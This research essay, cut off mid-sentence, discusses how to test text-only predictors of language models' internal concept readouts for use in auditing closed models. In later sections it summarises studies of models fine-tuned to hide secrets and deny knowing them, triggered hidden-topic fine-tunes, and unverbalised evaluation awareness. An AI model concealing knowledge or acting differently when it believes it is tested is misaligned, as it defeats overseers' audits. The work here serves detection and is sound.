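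Yang and colleagues found that models that know both facts combined them without writing anything down about a third as often on SOCRATES as on a similar dataset without the filters. In an older dataset about celebrities, the subject and answer appeared together in a single public text collection for 85% of the questions. On SOCRATES, the best models of 2024 succeeded more than 80% of the time when the intermediate was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year.

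Later datasets use other filters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) caps each answer at 20% of the questions of one type and drops any type with fewer than ten different answers. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) uses five versions of each question. One asks for the capital of Stephen Harper's country of citizenship, and another asks for "the capital of Stephen Harper". A model that answers "Ottawa" to the second version can do so without using the country.

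The filters in these datasets make the questions more likely to require the intermediate, so the datasets would give a predictor cleaner labels. But a predictor could still infer the intermediate from the answer. In SOCRATES, 5,118 of the 7,232 questions (71%, about the same share as the easy items in the invented example) ask who won a prize in some year, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature in a person's birth year. Hardly anyone wins such a prize twice, so the winner's name almost always identifies the year. The 124 questions that ask which country hosted an event in a person's birth year, such as the Summer Olympics or the Eurovision Song Contest, would suit a predictor better, because a country can host such an event more than once.

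### Questions where the cues disagree

The developer can stop the predictor from using the answer by collecting questions that share an answer but need different intermediates. For example, "eight" is the number of legs on the animal that spins webs (spider), arms on the sea creature with three hearts (octopus), and planets orbiting the star nearest to Earth (Sun). The answer-only baseline receives "eight" each time, so its top guess is always the same and can be right for only one of the three. A cap like the 20% rule would help here if it applied to concepts, so that no concept accounted for more than 20% of the items with the same answer.

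In a purer case, Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on something else. The readout showed "orange" and "lemon" when the model was told to think about citrus fruits, and "nine" and then "seven" when it was told to work out 3² − 2. The copied sentence was the same both times, so an answer-only baseline could not distinguish the two runs. An input-only baseline would probably do well, though, because the concepts are easy to guess from the instructions.

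Wrong answers can expose a predictor that relies on the question alone. Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country that won the 2010 men's football World Cup (Spain). If the model answers "Amsterdam", it may have retrieved the Netherlands, the losing finalist. If it answers "Barcelona", it probably had the right country but got the capital wrong. An input-only baseline predicts "Spain" in both cases. A predictor that uses the answer could distinguish them, and its predictions can be checked against the readout.

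SOCRATES has many such items, because models in 2024 failed most of the questions about years despite knowing both facts. But the labels may be poor. When Yang and colleagues looked inside Mistral 7B, they found the intermediate less often for questions about years than for questions about countries, and a year may not be a single token that a lens can find. Li and colleagues suggest a related test for activation readers, using inputs that two models answer differently. Testing a text-only predictor on these inputs would also reduce the bias towards hard questions, since one of the two models is often right.

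A developer can also create wrong answers whose cause is known. If the developer replaces "spider" with "ant" inside the model, as Anthropic did, the correct label is "ant". A few hundred attempts would give a usable test set if the source model responds to such swaps as well as Sonnet 4.5 did. Real errors may arise differently, so the scores on these cases belong in a separate row.

Other interventions change the readout but not the text. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" inside the model did not stop it from writing fluent Spanish. The runs with and without the replacement have the same text but different labels, so a text-only predictor that must choose between the two languages can be right on only half of them.

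The test is still worth running because it can expose a leak. A score above 50% on such pairs would mean the predictor is getting information from something other than the text, perhaps a file name or the order of the traces.

### When the model took the shortcut too

A predictor's developer could object that the model itself may have reached the answer by association. Language models also learn from text in which "Paris" and "France" appear together, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can often answer a two-step question without the middle step. If "France" is in the readout only because the model was about to say "Paris", a predictor that infers "France" from "Paris" has described the model accurately.

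The objection is fair, and the baselines can't resolve it, because the text and the label are the same whether "France" was a step in the reasoning or a by-product of the answer. The developer can test this with an intervention, replacing "France" with "China" inside the source model and rerunning the question about Zidane. If the answer changes to "Beijing", the model was using the country to find the capital. If it stays "Paris", "France" was probably a by-product.

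After sorting the items this way, the developer can compare the predictor's confidence in "France" across the two groups, among items with the same answer. A predictor that follows the reasoning should be more confident where the swap changed the answer. If it is equally confident in both groups, it predicts which words appear in a readout but not which of them the model used. Its predictions could still give an auditor hypotheses to check, but they would be poor evidence of how a closed model reached an answer.

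In Anthropic's broader test, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words succeeded in none of 48 at normal strength. A failed swap is therefore decent evidence that the model didn't use a particular country, but almost no evidence that it didn't use a particular number.

Successful swaps can also be misleading if the vector for "France" is partly a vector for "Paris", as it may be in the open Qwen model that Neel Nanda's team tested. The developer should apply Anthropic's timing test and keep only the items where swapping the intermediate takes effect before swapping the answer does.

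## What does a test on a held-out model show?

A predictor can pass every shortcut test on a source model and still fail on a closed model, because its training included readouts from the source model but none from the closed one. Developers can best approximate prediction on a closed model by testing the predictor on a held-out model, which is an open model whose traces they exclude from training. The conclusions this test supports depend on how much the held-out model has in common with the source models.

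No one appears to have published a held-out test of a complete text-only predictor of internal readouts. The closest result is in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), where a model trained on a weaker surrogate's traces reconstructed DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with a token-overlap F1 score of 52.76 out of 100. That model predicted text rather than readouts of activations. The tests below are therefore proposals, and the evidence for them comes from studies of other tools.

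### Six ways to divide the data

The splits are in order of how much a good score proves.

| Kept out of training | What training and test still share | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts on a source model | Weights, lens, topics | The predictor handles new questions to a model whose readouts are already available |
| New concepts | Weights, lens, related words | It can name concepts that never appeared in its labels |
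| New fine-tune of a source model | Most of what the base model learned | Its guesses survive some further training |
| New model from the same family | Developer, vocabulary, much of the training data | It works across sizes or versions |
| New family | Public web text, type of lens, perhaps another model's outputs | It works across developers |
| Much larger model | The same as for a new family, if the developer is also new | It works beyond the scale of its source models |

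When the test uses new prompts, the main source of leakage is near-duplicates. If the training set contains the spider question and the test set contains a paraphrase of it, the predictor can repeat a memorized label, so all versions of a question belong on the same side of the split.

The developer holds out the concept "spider" by removing every trace with "spider" in its readout from the training data. A classifier with a fixed list of concepts would then learn that "spider" is always absent and give it a probability near zero. A language model that takes each concept's name as input could still score "spider" correctly, helped by related labels such as "arachnid" if those remain in the training data.

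A test on a held-out model also needs new prompts and preferably new concepts. If the held-out model answers questions that the source models answered in the predictor's training data, the predictor can recall the source models' readouts.

Fine-tuning changes some readouts and probably leaves most unchanged. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the Jacobian lens showing "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. A predictor trained on that model's base version could miss both words and still score well on everyday questions. The developer should therefore compute a separate score for the prompts on which fine-tuning changed the readout.

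Models from one family usually share a developer and much of their training text. Models from different families can also be related, because developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs. If a held-out model was trained on a source model's outputs, it may have learned to reach its answers through the same intermediate concepts, which would make the test easier than the term "held-out" suggests. Outsiders often can't check this because many developers don't publish their training data.

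Shared training data makes a test misleading only if the held-out model shares more with the source models than the closed model does. Closed models are also trained on public web text, so the developer doesn't need a held-out model that was never trained on it. The bigger worry is a held-out model that is nearly a copy of a source model, such as a minor update.

Holding out a model much larger than the training models tests extrapolation. This matters because the strongest closed models may be more capable than any open one, and may have memorised answers that smaller models work out in steps. Holding out the largest open model gives some idea of how scores change with size, but it does not test whether the results extend from that model to a closed one.

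### Testing on fine-tunes that training never included

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a large version of the fine-tune split to test Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that needs the model's weights. It trains a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it.

Researchers made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a different hidden topic and a trigger phrase containing a random three-digit code. One copy brought the NBA, the American basketball league, into its answers when a message opened with the right code, and otherwise answered normally. They trained the added weights on 4,660 copies and tested them on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?"

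A language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. In one comparison, Diff Interpretation Tuning averaged 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned copy directly averaged 1.21, and having another model guess the topic from 20 ordinary questions and answers averaged 1.38. The method also scored well when the trigger was an invisible character that had not appeared in training, at 4.66 or 4.58 depending on where the character was. It still did well on larger fine-tuning changes than those in its training, although its scores dropped on one of two models when fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

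Scores rose steadily with the number of copies in training. A text-only predictor may also need many traces from many models, but there are far fewer independently trained open models than the thousands of copies Goel and colleagues could make. Their copies all came from the same base model, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform on an unfamiliar model family.

The questions-only results are less encouraging for text-only prediction. When the researchers put the trigger in front of the 20 questions, a model reading only the replies did about as well as Diff Interpretation Tuning. But this required knowing the trigger, and an auditor of a closed model would not know it.

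### The same lens on both sides

The developer uses the same kind of lens to make the training and test labels, so a flaw common to lenses on many models can raise the score. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* traces the filler-word readouts to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions, which are positions in the residual stream with unusually large values. If other models' lenses have similar flaws, a predictor could learn to predict filler words on the source models and score well by doing the same on the held-out model.

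*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) measures how similar lenses are across 23 language models from five families by comparing the angles between words' lens vectors. Unrelated models score about 0, and identical arrangements score 1. Pairs of models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers. The output matrices alone scored 0.64. When the researchers replaced the trained layers of ten models with random ones but kept the trained output matrices, the lenses still scored 0.57.

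So most of the similarity between lenses would exist even if the layers had learned nothing. The trained layers add to it, and removing the effect of ordinary word statistics lowered the score only to 0.72. But these figures compare whole lenses, and no one seems to have measured how often the readouts of different models agree on the same prompt.

The shared vocabulary also limits the test. Only 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words passed Murphy and Brostow's filter, which mainly required a word to be a single token in all five families. If the developer tests on other words, some of the errors will come from how a model splits them into tokens.

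Scoring the predictor against labels from a second lens on the held-out model, such as the R-lens, is a partial check. If the score drops sharply under R-lens labels, the predictor has probably learned features of the Jacobian lens. A similar score under both lenses is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because both use the model's output matrix. Labels that the developer has confirmed by intervention, such as swapping "spider" for "ant", are better but take more work to produce.

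The developer should also choose the lens settings before looking at the predictor's scores. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, fixed its readout layer in advance at two-thirds of each model's depth.

A new family can also make the labels worse. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers several times. In one test, the models had to describe a big match without naming the sport. In one model's middle layers, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word throughout, though weakly. Before attributing a low score on such a model to the predictor, the developer should check that the lens finds the intermediates in questions where they are known, like the spider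 question.

### The surrogate baseline

The most important comparison is with an open model run in place of the held-out one. The developer gives the open model the question and the held-out model's answer, applies a lens to the open model's activations, and uses the readout as the guess. This needs no training beyond fitting a lens, and collections like solarkyle's already include lenses for several models.

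Predictors have to beat this baseline because they can lower their loss just by learning what source models' readouts usually contain. If a predictor has learned only that, an auditor would do better to run a source model, which gives her real activations that she can also alter.

A surrogate's activations over the question don't depend on the answer that follows, which is a weakness a predictor might avoid. If the held-out model answers "Amsterdam" to the earlier question about the World Cup winner's capital, a surrogate that has learned who won will have "Spain" in its readout over the question, and only the later positions can reflect "Amsterdam". A predictor can use the answer from the start and may predict "Netherlands".

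The developer should either choose the surrogate without looking at the held-out readouts or use the most common readout among several surrogates, which is usually a stronger baseline than any single surrogate.

### How well one model stands in for another

The study by Chlenski and colleagues is the fullest test so far of whether one model can explain another. It compares the answers, reasons and internals of four Llama models, four Qwen models, two GPT models and one Gemini model. A model's reasons are the sentences whose deletion changes its answer. To compare internals, which is possible only for open models, the study examines how the same deletions change the last layer's activations.

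On BoolQ, the yes-or-no benchmark, models agreed more on answers than on reasons in all 55 pairs. Across all seven evaluation settings, which included other benchmarks, the same was true of 360 out of 385 comparisons. But the result on BoolQ reverses once the questions are restricted to those that both models answer correctly and that have the same correct answer. These are the median $r^2$ values:

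| Questions included | Agreement on answers | Agreement on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer is yes | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer is no | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models correctly answer yes, their answers can differ only in confidence. Selecting these cases causes some of the drop in correlation, because restricting a variable's range tends to lower its correlation with others. Chlenski and colleagues present the reversal as a useful diagnostic, and it is a reason to be careful with the slogan that models agree on what but disagree on why.

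They also estimated how much the models would agree on reasons by chance, and how much agreement was possible given noise. To estimate chance agreement, they shuffled one model's deletion effects among sentences with the same position and role, in questions where the correct answer and each model's answer were the same. This left an $r^2$ of 0.175, mostly because deleting the question itself affects every model similarly. With only the sentences of the passage included, chance agreement dropped to 0.017, while the observed agreement was 0.404. To estimate the limit set by noise, they ran each model five times. Even the noisiest pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could have reached 0.913, so noise explains little of the disagreement.

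The internal comparison used five open models. They agreed closely on how much attention they paid to each sentence (0.904). But one model's attention explained only 0.002 of the variation in another's deletion effects when direction was included, and about 0.20 when only size was considered. The models also agreed on how far a deletion moved the activations (0.843), but much less on whether it moved them towards yes or no (0.201). Much of the 0.843 agreement comes from the sentences' roles, and it falls to 0.599 among passage sentences alone. This is a warning to developers that models can have similar readouts of concepts that do little to produce their answers.

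Models from the same family agreed less often on answers than models from different families (0.710 versus 0.726), but more often on reasons (0.489 versus 0.439). Pairs of one open and one closed model scored 0.404 on reasons. However, the smallest Qwen model lowers the within-family figures, and only three open–closed pairs came from the same family.

Chlenski and colleagues then tested when an open model explains a closed one well, using Qwen 2.5 14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. They sorted questions by support, meaning how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen's most important passage sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's most important sentence 63% of the time in the top third, and chance was 29%. Support depends only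 on the surrogate, so an auditor could use it to decide which explanations of a closed model to trust.

The surrogate was much worse at explaining errors. When one of the six hosted models answered wrongly and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, they had the same top sentence in 66–80% of cases in the top third. When Qwen answered correctly, they did so in only 40–49%. Auditors are often most interested in errors, where an open model is least likely to have reasoned the same way.

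Chlenski and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses an open model to explain a closed one should measure how valid the open model is for the kind of claim they want to make. Agreement on answers still helps in choosing an open model, because across the 55 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with agreement on reasons. They tested classification tasks, where a model chooses from a few labels, and did not compare concept readouts.

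### The ceiling, and the items that matter most

Differences between models with identical transcripts also limit the predictor, as the equality between $H(C\mid X,Y)$ and $I(C;M\mid X,Y)$ implies. For question $i$, let $p_i(c)$ be the share of models, among those that would give the same answer, whose top concept is $c$. The best accuracy that any text-only predictor can reach on $N$ questions is

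$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_c\, p_i(c)$$

This is the agreement ceiling. It assumes that the held-out model is like a random draw from the same population of models and that the text doesn't identify it. In the invented example of 100 models that all answer "eight", the ceiling is 70%, and a surrogate picked at random from them would match the held-out model 58% of the time.

With few source models, the developer can only estimate a range for the ceiling. The share of those models with the most common readout overestimates the ceiling on average, because some agreement is luck. Predicting each model's readout by a vote of the others gives an accuracy that is too low on average. With five models drawn from the invented population, the two estimates would average about 0.75 and 0.61.

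The overall score also says little about what makes the held-out model different. If $c^H_i$ is its top concept on question $i$ and $c^S_i$ is the most common top concept among the source models, the informative items are

$$D = \{\, i : c^H_i \neq c^S_i \,\}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the held-out model matches the source models on 850 of 1,000 questions and differs on 150. A vote of the surrogates scores 85%. The predictor gets 835 of the 850 right and 25 of the 150, or 86% in total. It beats the surrogates by one percentage point but misses 125 of the 150 questions on which the held-out model differs.

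The surrogate vote scores zero on $D$ by construction, so it isn't a meaningful baseline there. A predictor could raise its score on $D$ by departing from the vote at random, so the developer should also report the predictor's errors outside $D$, which are 15 out of 850 here.

Lens noise will put some items in $D$. The developer can refit the held-out model's lens on different text and drop the items whose top concept changes.

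### Five models are five observations

These numbers are also invented. A developer has five open models, trains the predictor on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each model has been held out. The score is precision at 1.

| Held-out model | Predictor | Surrogate baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
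| D | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

If each model answered 2,000 questions, a program that treated all 10,000 answers as independent would give a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.54. That interval describes how the predictor would do on more questions to these five models. An auditor wants to know about other models, and for that the sample size is five. The standard deviation of the five scores is 0.131, so the interval is

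$$0.53 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.131}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.37 \text{ to } 0.69$$

The 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for the spread being estimated from only five values. More questions per model would hardly narrow this interval, because most of its width comes from differences between models. With the same spread, the developer would need about 29 models for an interval of plus or minus 0.05.

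That interval is for the average over many models. For a single new model, such as the closed one, the corresponding range is about 0.13 to 0.93. These calculations assume that the models are a random sample with roughly bell-shaped scores, which is doubtful with five models and one outlier. The five scores also aren't fully independent, because their training sets overlap.

The difference column shows that the predictor beats the surrogate on four of the five models, but the interval for the mean difference is −0.02 to 0.06, so the developer can't rule out that the predictor is no better on average.

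Model E's score matters most. If A to D come from one family and E from another, E's 0.30 is the only score for an unfamiliar family, and the mean of 0.53 mostly reflects performance on models similar to those the predictor was trained on. In that case the developer should hold out whole families at a time.

### Checking predictions about the closed model

The closed model comes with no labels, but its developer could make some by fitting a lens to that exact version of the model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda thinks this is feasible even on frontier models and would like to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models, so compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

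The auditor would choose the prompts and record the predictions before the developer ran the lens. The developer could then return the readouts or only a score. About 400 prompts would give an interval of plus or minus 0.05 around a score of 0.5. If the developer reports honestly, the test would show how well the predictor matches that lens, on that version of the model, for that kind of prompt.

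Anthropic has published some readouts from closed models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, including the "spider" readout from Claude Sonnet 4.5. These readouts make a poor test set because the researchers chose many of them as illustrations, and a predictor built on a recent language model may have been trained on them.

An auditor with limited access to activations could run the lens herself instead of relying on the developer's report. If she could also change the activations, she could test whether a predicted concept affected the answer. A week of access might be enough to validate the predictor, which she could then use on transcripts after the access ended. This is probably the method's most realistic use.

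The validation would no longer apply once the model changed. Chlenski and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite five times and got identical results, but these correlated at only 0.925 with the deletion effects they had measured about two months earlier. They attribute the shift to changes in the hosted model.

Without the developer's help, the auditor can test predictions only through the model's behaviour. Suppose the predictor gives "spider" a probability of 0.7 for a closed model that answered "eight". She could ask the question again after a story in which spiders have ten legs. A model that identifies the animal first should tend to answer "ten", while one that memorised a link between webs and eight legs should tend to answer "eight".

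She would need to calibrate this on open models, where she can check the readouts. If 90% of the models with "spider" in their readouts answer "ten", and 30% of the others do (invented numbers), an answer of "ten" raises the probability of "spider" from 0.7 to

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.9}{0.7\times 0.9 + 0.3\times 0.3} = 0.875$$

The test is most useful on questions where the predictor and the surrogates disagree, because the result can then support one over the other. A pass would show that the closed model behaves like open models that have the concept, but not that the concept was present when the model first answered "eight", because the story changes the input and the 90% and 30% figures may not hold for a closed model.

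## Does the predictor add anything to reading the transcript or asking the model?

An auditor with a closed model's transcript can guess at its intermediate concepts without a predictor. She can give the transcript to a capable language model and ask which concepts the closed model probably used to reach its answer. If she has labelled examples, she can train a simple word-count classifier, and while the closed model is still available, she can ask it more questions. These methods all take less work than collecting white-box traces from several open models, so the predictor is worth building only if it outperforms them. No one appears to have compared them with the predictor, but researchers have tested each one on related problems.

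### A language model that has seen no traces

A language model with no special training would list "spider" for the spider question. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary Llama that read only the input text matched a trained activation reader. A predictor fine-tuned from a language model starts with this ability, so part of its score comes from what the model could do before it was trained on any traces.

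For a fair comparison, the developer should give the untrained model the predictor's list of concepts and perhaps ten example traces from the source models. With only an open question, it might answer that the model under study identified the animal and then recalled how many legs it has. That answer is sensible, but it would score badly against a label such as "spider, arachnid, insect, crawl, count".

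Even then, the fine-tuned predictor could do better for reasons that don't help an auditor. Besides anything it learns about how models get from questions to answers, it learns how long labels usually are and which words the lens tends to produce. To separate these effects, the developer can train another copy of the same language model on the same questions and answers, but with concept lists that a language model generated from the text alone. This copy learns the task and its format without any information from activations.

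Suppose that, on a held-out model, precision at 5 is 0.30 for the untrained model, 0.37 for the copy trained on guesses and 0.39 for the predictor trained on real readouts (invented numbers). Training added 0.09, but the readouts account for only 0.02 of that, so the developer could have skipped nearly all the white-box work. Some of the 0.02 may reflect words the lens returns unusually often, so the developer should repeat the comparison on concepts confirmed by swaps inside the held-out model.

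A second experiment would test whether a more accurate list is also more useful. It would give auditors transcripts from models with known hidden facts and count how often they find the fact with the transcript alone, with the untrained model's guesses added, and with the predictor's list added. Without the untrained model's guesses, the developer couldn't tell whether the predictor helped or whether any list of suggestions would have.

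### Word counts against a strong reader

A stronger reader doesn't always get more out of a text. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, built nine tasks that are hard to solve by reading a model's written reasoning. They compared GPT-5.2, with and without examples, with probes on the model's activations and with a word-count classifier. The classifier weights each word $w$ in a document $d$ by

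$$\text{weight}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d)\,\log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is how often the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every document gets a weight of zero. The classifier learns a coefficient for each word and adds up the results, ignoring word order.

Most tasks score a method by multiplying the share of positive cases it identifies by the share of negative cases it rejects. Random guessing gets 0.25, and always predicting yes gets zero.

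One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers determined the correct answers by generating 50 continuations from each point, and they balanced the test set so that the length of the reasoning did not help predict the answer. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance when its examples and settings came from other subjects, because it predicted that the reasoning would end in 93% to 100% of cases, when the true share was half. The trained classifiers, including the one that counted words, did far better.

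This is the best evidence for a text-only predictor. The word-count classifier had the same text as GPT-5.2, so its advantage came from about 46,000 labelled examples. Training on what a model does can teach a simple classifier cues that a much stronger language model misses. But the test set had only 58 passages, and the researchers tried GPT-5.2 at medium effort with a few prompts. They don't claim that no language model could do the task.

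The other tasks are less encouraging. Methods other than language models outperformed them on six of the nine, but these methods include probes, which need activations. Probes were clearly the best at predicting whether Gemma 3 27B would use a command to delete itself after being told repeatedly that it was wrong. Word counts did only moderately better than chance.

Another task was to tell whether a model had worked out an answer for itself or deferred to a hint from "a Stanford professor". On familiar kinds of question, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and a classifier using word counts scored 0.65. On everyday physical reasoning, which the classifier hadn't trained on, its score fell to 0.40 because it had learned the vocabulary of its training questions. GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46, while one kind of probe scored 0.67. A concept predictor would have to work on a new model as well as new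 subjects.

In a comment under Neel Nanda's review of the Jacobian lens, a reader reports a similar comparison. They used Neuronpedia's lens for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect when the model silently followed a hint. On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746 and a word-count classifier scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control inputs with no hidden hint, the lens scored 0.591. The reader calls this chance, but their interval, 0.532 to 0.659, excludes 0.5. This is an informal result on one small model and deserves little weight. Still, if a lens that reads real activations only narrowly beats word counts, a predictor of the lens's output has little room to do better.

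A predictor computes its list from the text, so the list can't be a better guide to a particular hidden property, such as whether the model followed a hint, than the best text classifier trained to detect that property. But the predictor doesn't need labelled examples of the property. An auditor who knows what she is looking for and has examples should train a classifier, though an open-ended list may be more useful to one who doesn't know what to look for.

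### Asking the closed model

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, asked a model about 50 further questions after each answer, such as whether it could explain the answer. With $x$ the original question, $a$ the model's answer and $q_j$ a follow-up question, each feature is

$$z_j = P(\text{yes}\mid x, a, q_j)$$

They added the model's stated confidence before and after seeing its answer, and on tasks with fixed options, its probability for each option. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from these numbers whether the original answer was correct. These are the AUCs for Llama 3 8B, next to those of a linear classifier trained on the model's activations:

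| Task | Activations | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open questions) | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.98 | 0.86 |

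The follow-up method scored higher than the white-box classifier on four tasks and lower on three. The classifier used only the activation at the last token, so a better activation reader might have changed some of these results. The follow-up method was less impressive on hosted models, scoring about 0.68 on Natural Questions for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. This was slightly below the best method that samples several answers and measures their agreement.

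These experiments predict whether an answer is right, and Sam and colleagues say they treat the features as abstract inputs, not as explanations of the model's behaviour. One of their tests supports this choice. When they replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated passages of text, the model's responses still helped the classifier, though usually less. The classifier was picking up patterns in how the model responds, whether or not its replies were true.

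That could make follow-up questions useful to the concept predictor. The developer could ask every source model the same 50 questions and store the answers in the white-box traces. The predictor would receive $x$, $y$ and the list of $z_j$, and learn which patterns of answers go with which readouts. It would not rely on the closed model to describe its own reasoning accurately. Similar features identified GPT-4o-mini among four models with an AUC of 0.998, so they do differ between models. Nobody has shown that they differ in the way that readouts do.

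The auditor would need access to the closed model, so the predictor could no longer work from a saved transcript alone. Where the interface returns no probabilities, she could estimate them by sampling, which reduced AUC by less than two points when Sam and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5. Asking 50 questions with 20 samples each would take 1,000 short queries per transcript.

Asking the model what it was thinking takes less work, but the answers are harder to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Without being asked, Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated 11.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 only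 2.3%. Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested. But the answers don't prove that it was more aware during the interaction, because the question may have led it to consider the possibility for the first time.

### When the model conceals something

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained open models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A small language model, acting as the auditor, read one transcript, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and guessed the secret.

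The table shows its scores on ordinary prompts, where the reply may contain clues. For the secret word and the gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses. Random guessing would score 50 on the gender. For the instruction, the score is a grade out of 100 for the closest of five guesses.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
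| Transcript | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Transcript and logit-lens words from the secret-keeping model | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| Transcript and logit-lens words from the original model, before secret-keeping training | 19.4 | 13.3 | 51.5 |

The lens doubled the auditor's success with the secret word and helped with gender, but it worsened the auditor's guesses about the encoded instruction. Other white-box tools did better on that task. Comparing activations directly with the model's input vectors for each word raised the score to 48.8.

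Black-box techniques did best overall when the auditor could question the model directly. The secret-keepers usually refused to answer, so the transcript alone was almost useless. The most effective techniques gave the model the beginning of a text to continue, and they scored above 95 on both the encoded instruction and the gender. The best white-box scores were 52.2 for the instruction and 87.0 for the gender. The gender score came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many features. No technique worked well on the secret word under direct questioning, and the best found it 7.2% of the time.

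An auditor who can query the model should therefore try these techniques before building a predictor. Some require an interface that lets her write the start of the model's reply or part of the user's message, and not every company offers one. Cywiński and colleagues also note that their models may be easier than real cases, because each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning, and a longer conversation might have uncovered it without any special method.

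Evaluation awareness is harder to study because it varies by prompt and nobody knows the right answer for each one. To create a label, Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to a reply whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model not to write about tests in its reasoning. When the model's instructions said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of replies on every dataset in that comparison.

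They then tested whether white-box tools could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. The best Jacobian lens readout had a median AUC of 0.717 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.661 for the best linear probe and 0.632 for the best Activation Oracle readout. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of 22, 10 and 18 options, respectively, by their results on the same benchmarks. On one benchmark, none of the three clearly beat chance. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

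If the lens can barely detect evaluation awareness, its readouts are poor training labels for that concept, and the predictor would learn mostly noise about something auditors care about. Yet the text alone sometimes predicted the symbol well. On one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The model also added the symbol to 99.7% of its replies to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but to only 14.8% on WildChat, a collection of conversations with real users. A reader who noticed that a prompt looked like an exam might therefore predict the symbol well, but this was not tested in the study, which compared only white-box methods.

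### Ordinary thoughts for an unusual model

If a closed model writes an ordinary answer for an unusual reason, the predictor will report the ordinary reason, as it would for the invented memorisers. Auditors worry most about unusual models, so the predictor may be wrong in the cases where they most need it.

The last row of the secret-keeping table is an indirect test of this argument. The original model had the same architecture and most of the same training as the secret-keeper, but no secret. The words that the logit lens found in it cut the auditor's success with the secret word from 42.1% to 19.4%. A predictor trained on ordinary models learns to produce something close to that misleading list. However, the auditor had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have ignored the irrelevant words.

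In one exception to this argument, comparing the original model's activations directly with its input vectors produced words that slightly improved the guesses about the encoded instruction, from 23.7 to 27.4. The original model could already decode such messages to some extent, so some of its ordinary processing matched the secret-keeper's. A predictor can therefore be right about an unusual model when that model reaches its answer in the ordinary way.

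The most dangerous mistake would be to treat a harmless list as evidence of a harmless model. For an auditor who has already read the transcript, the odds that the model is concealing something change as follows:

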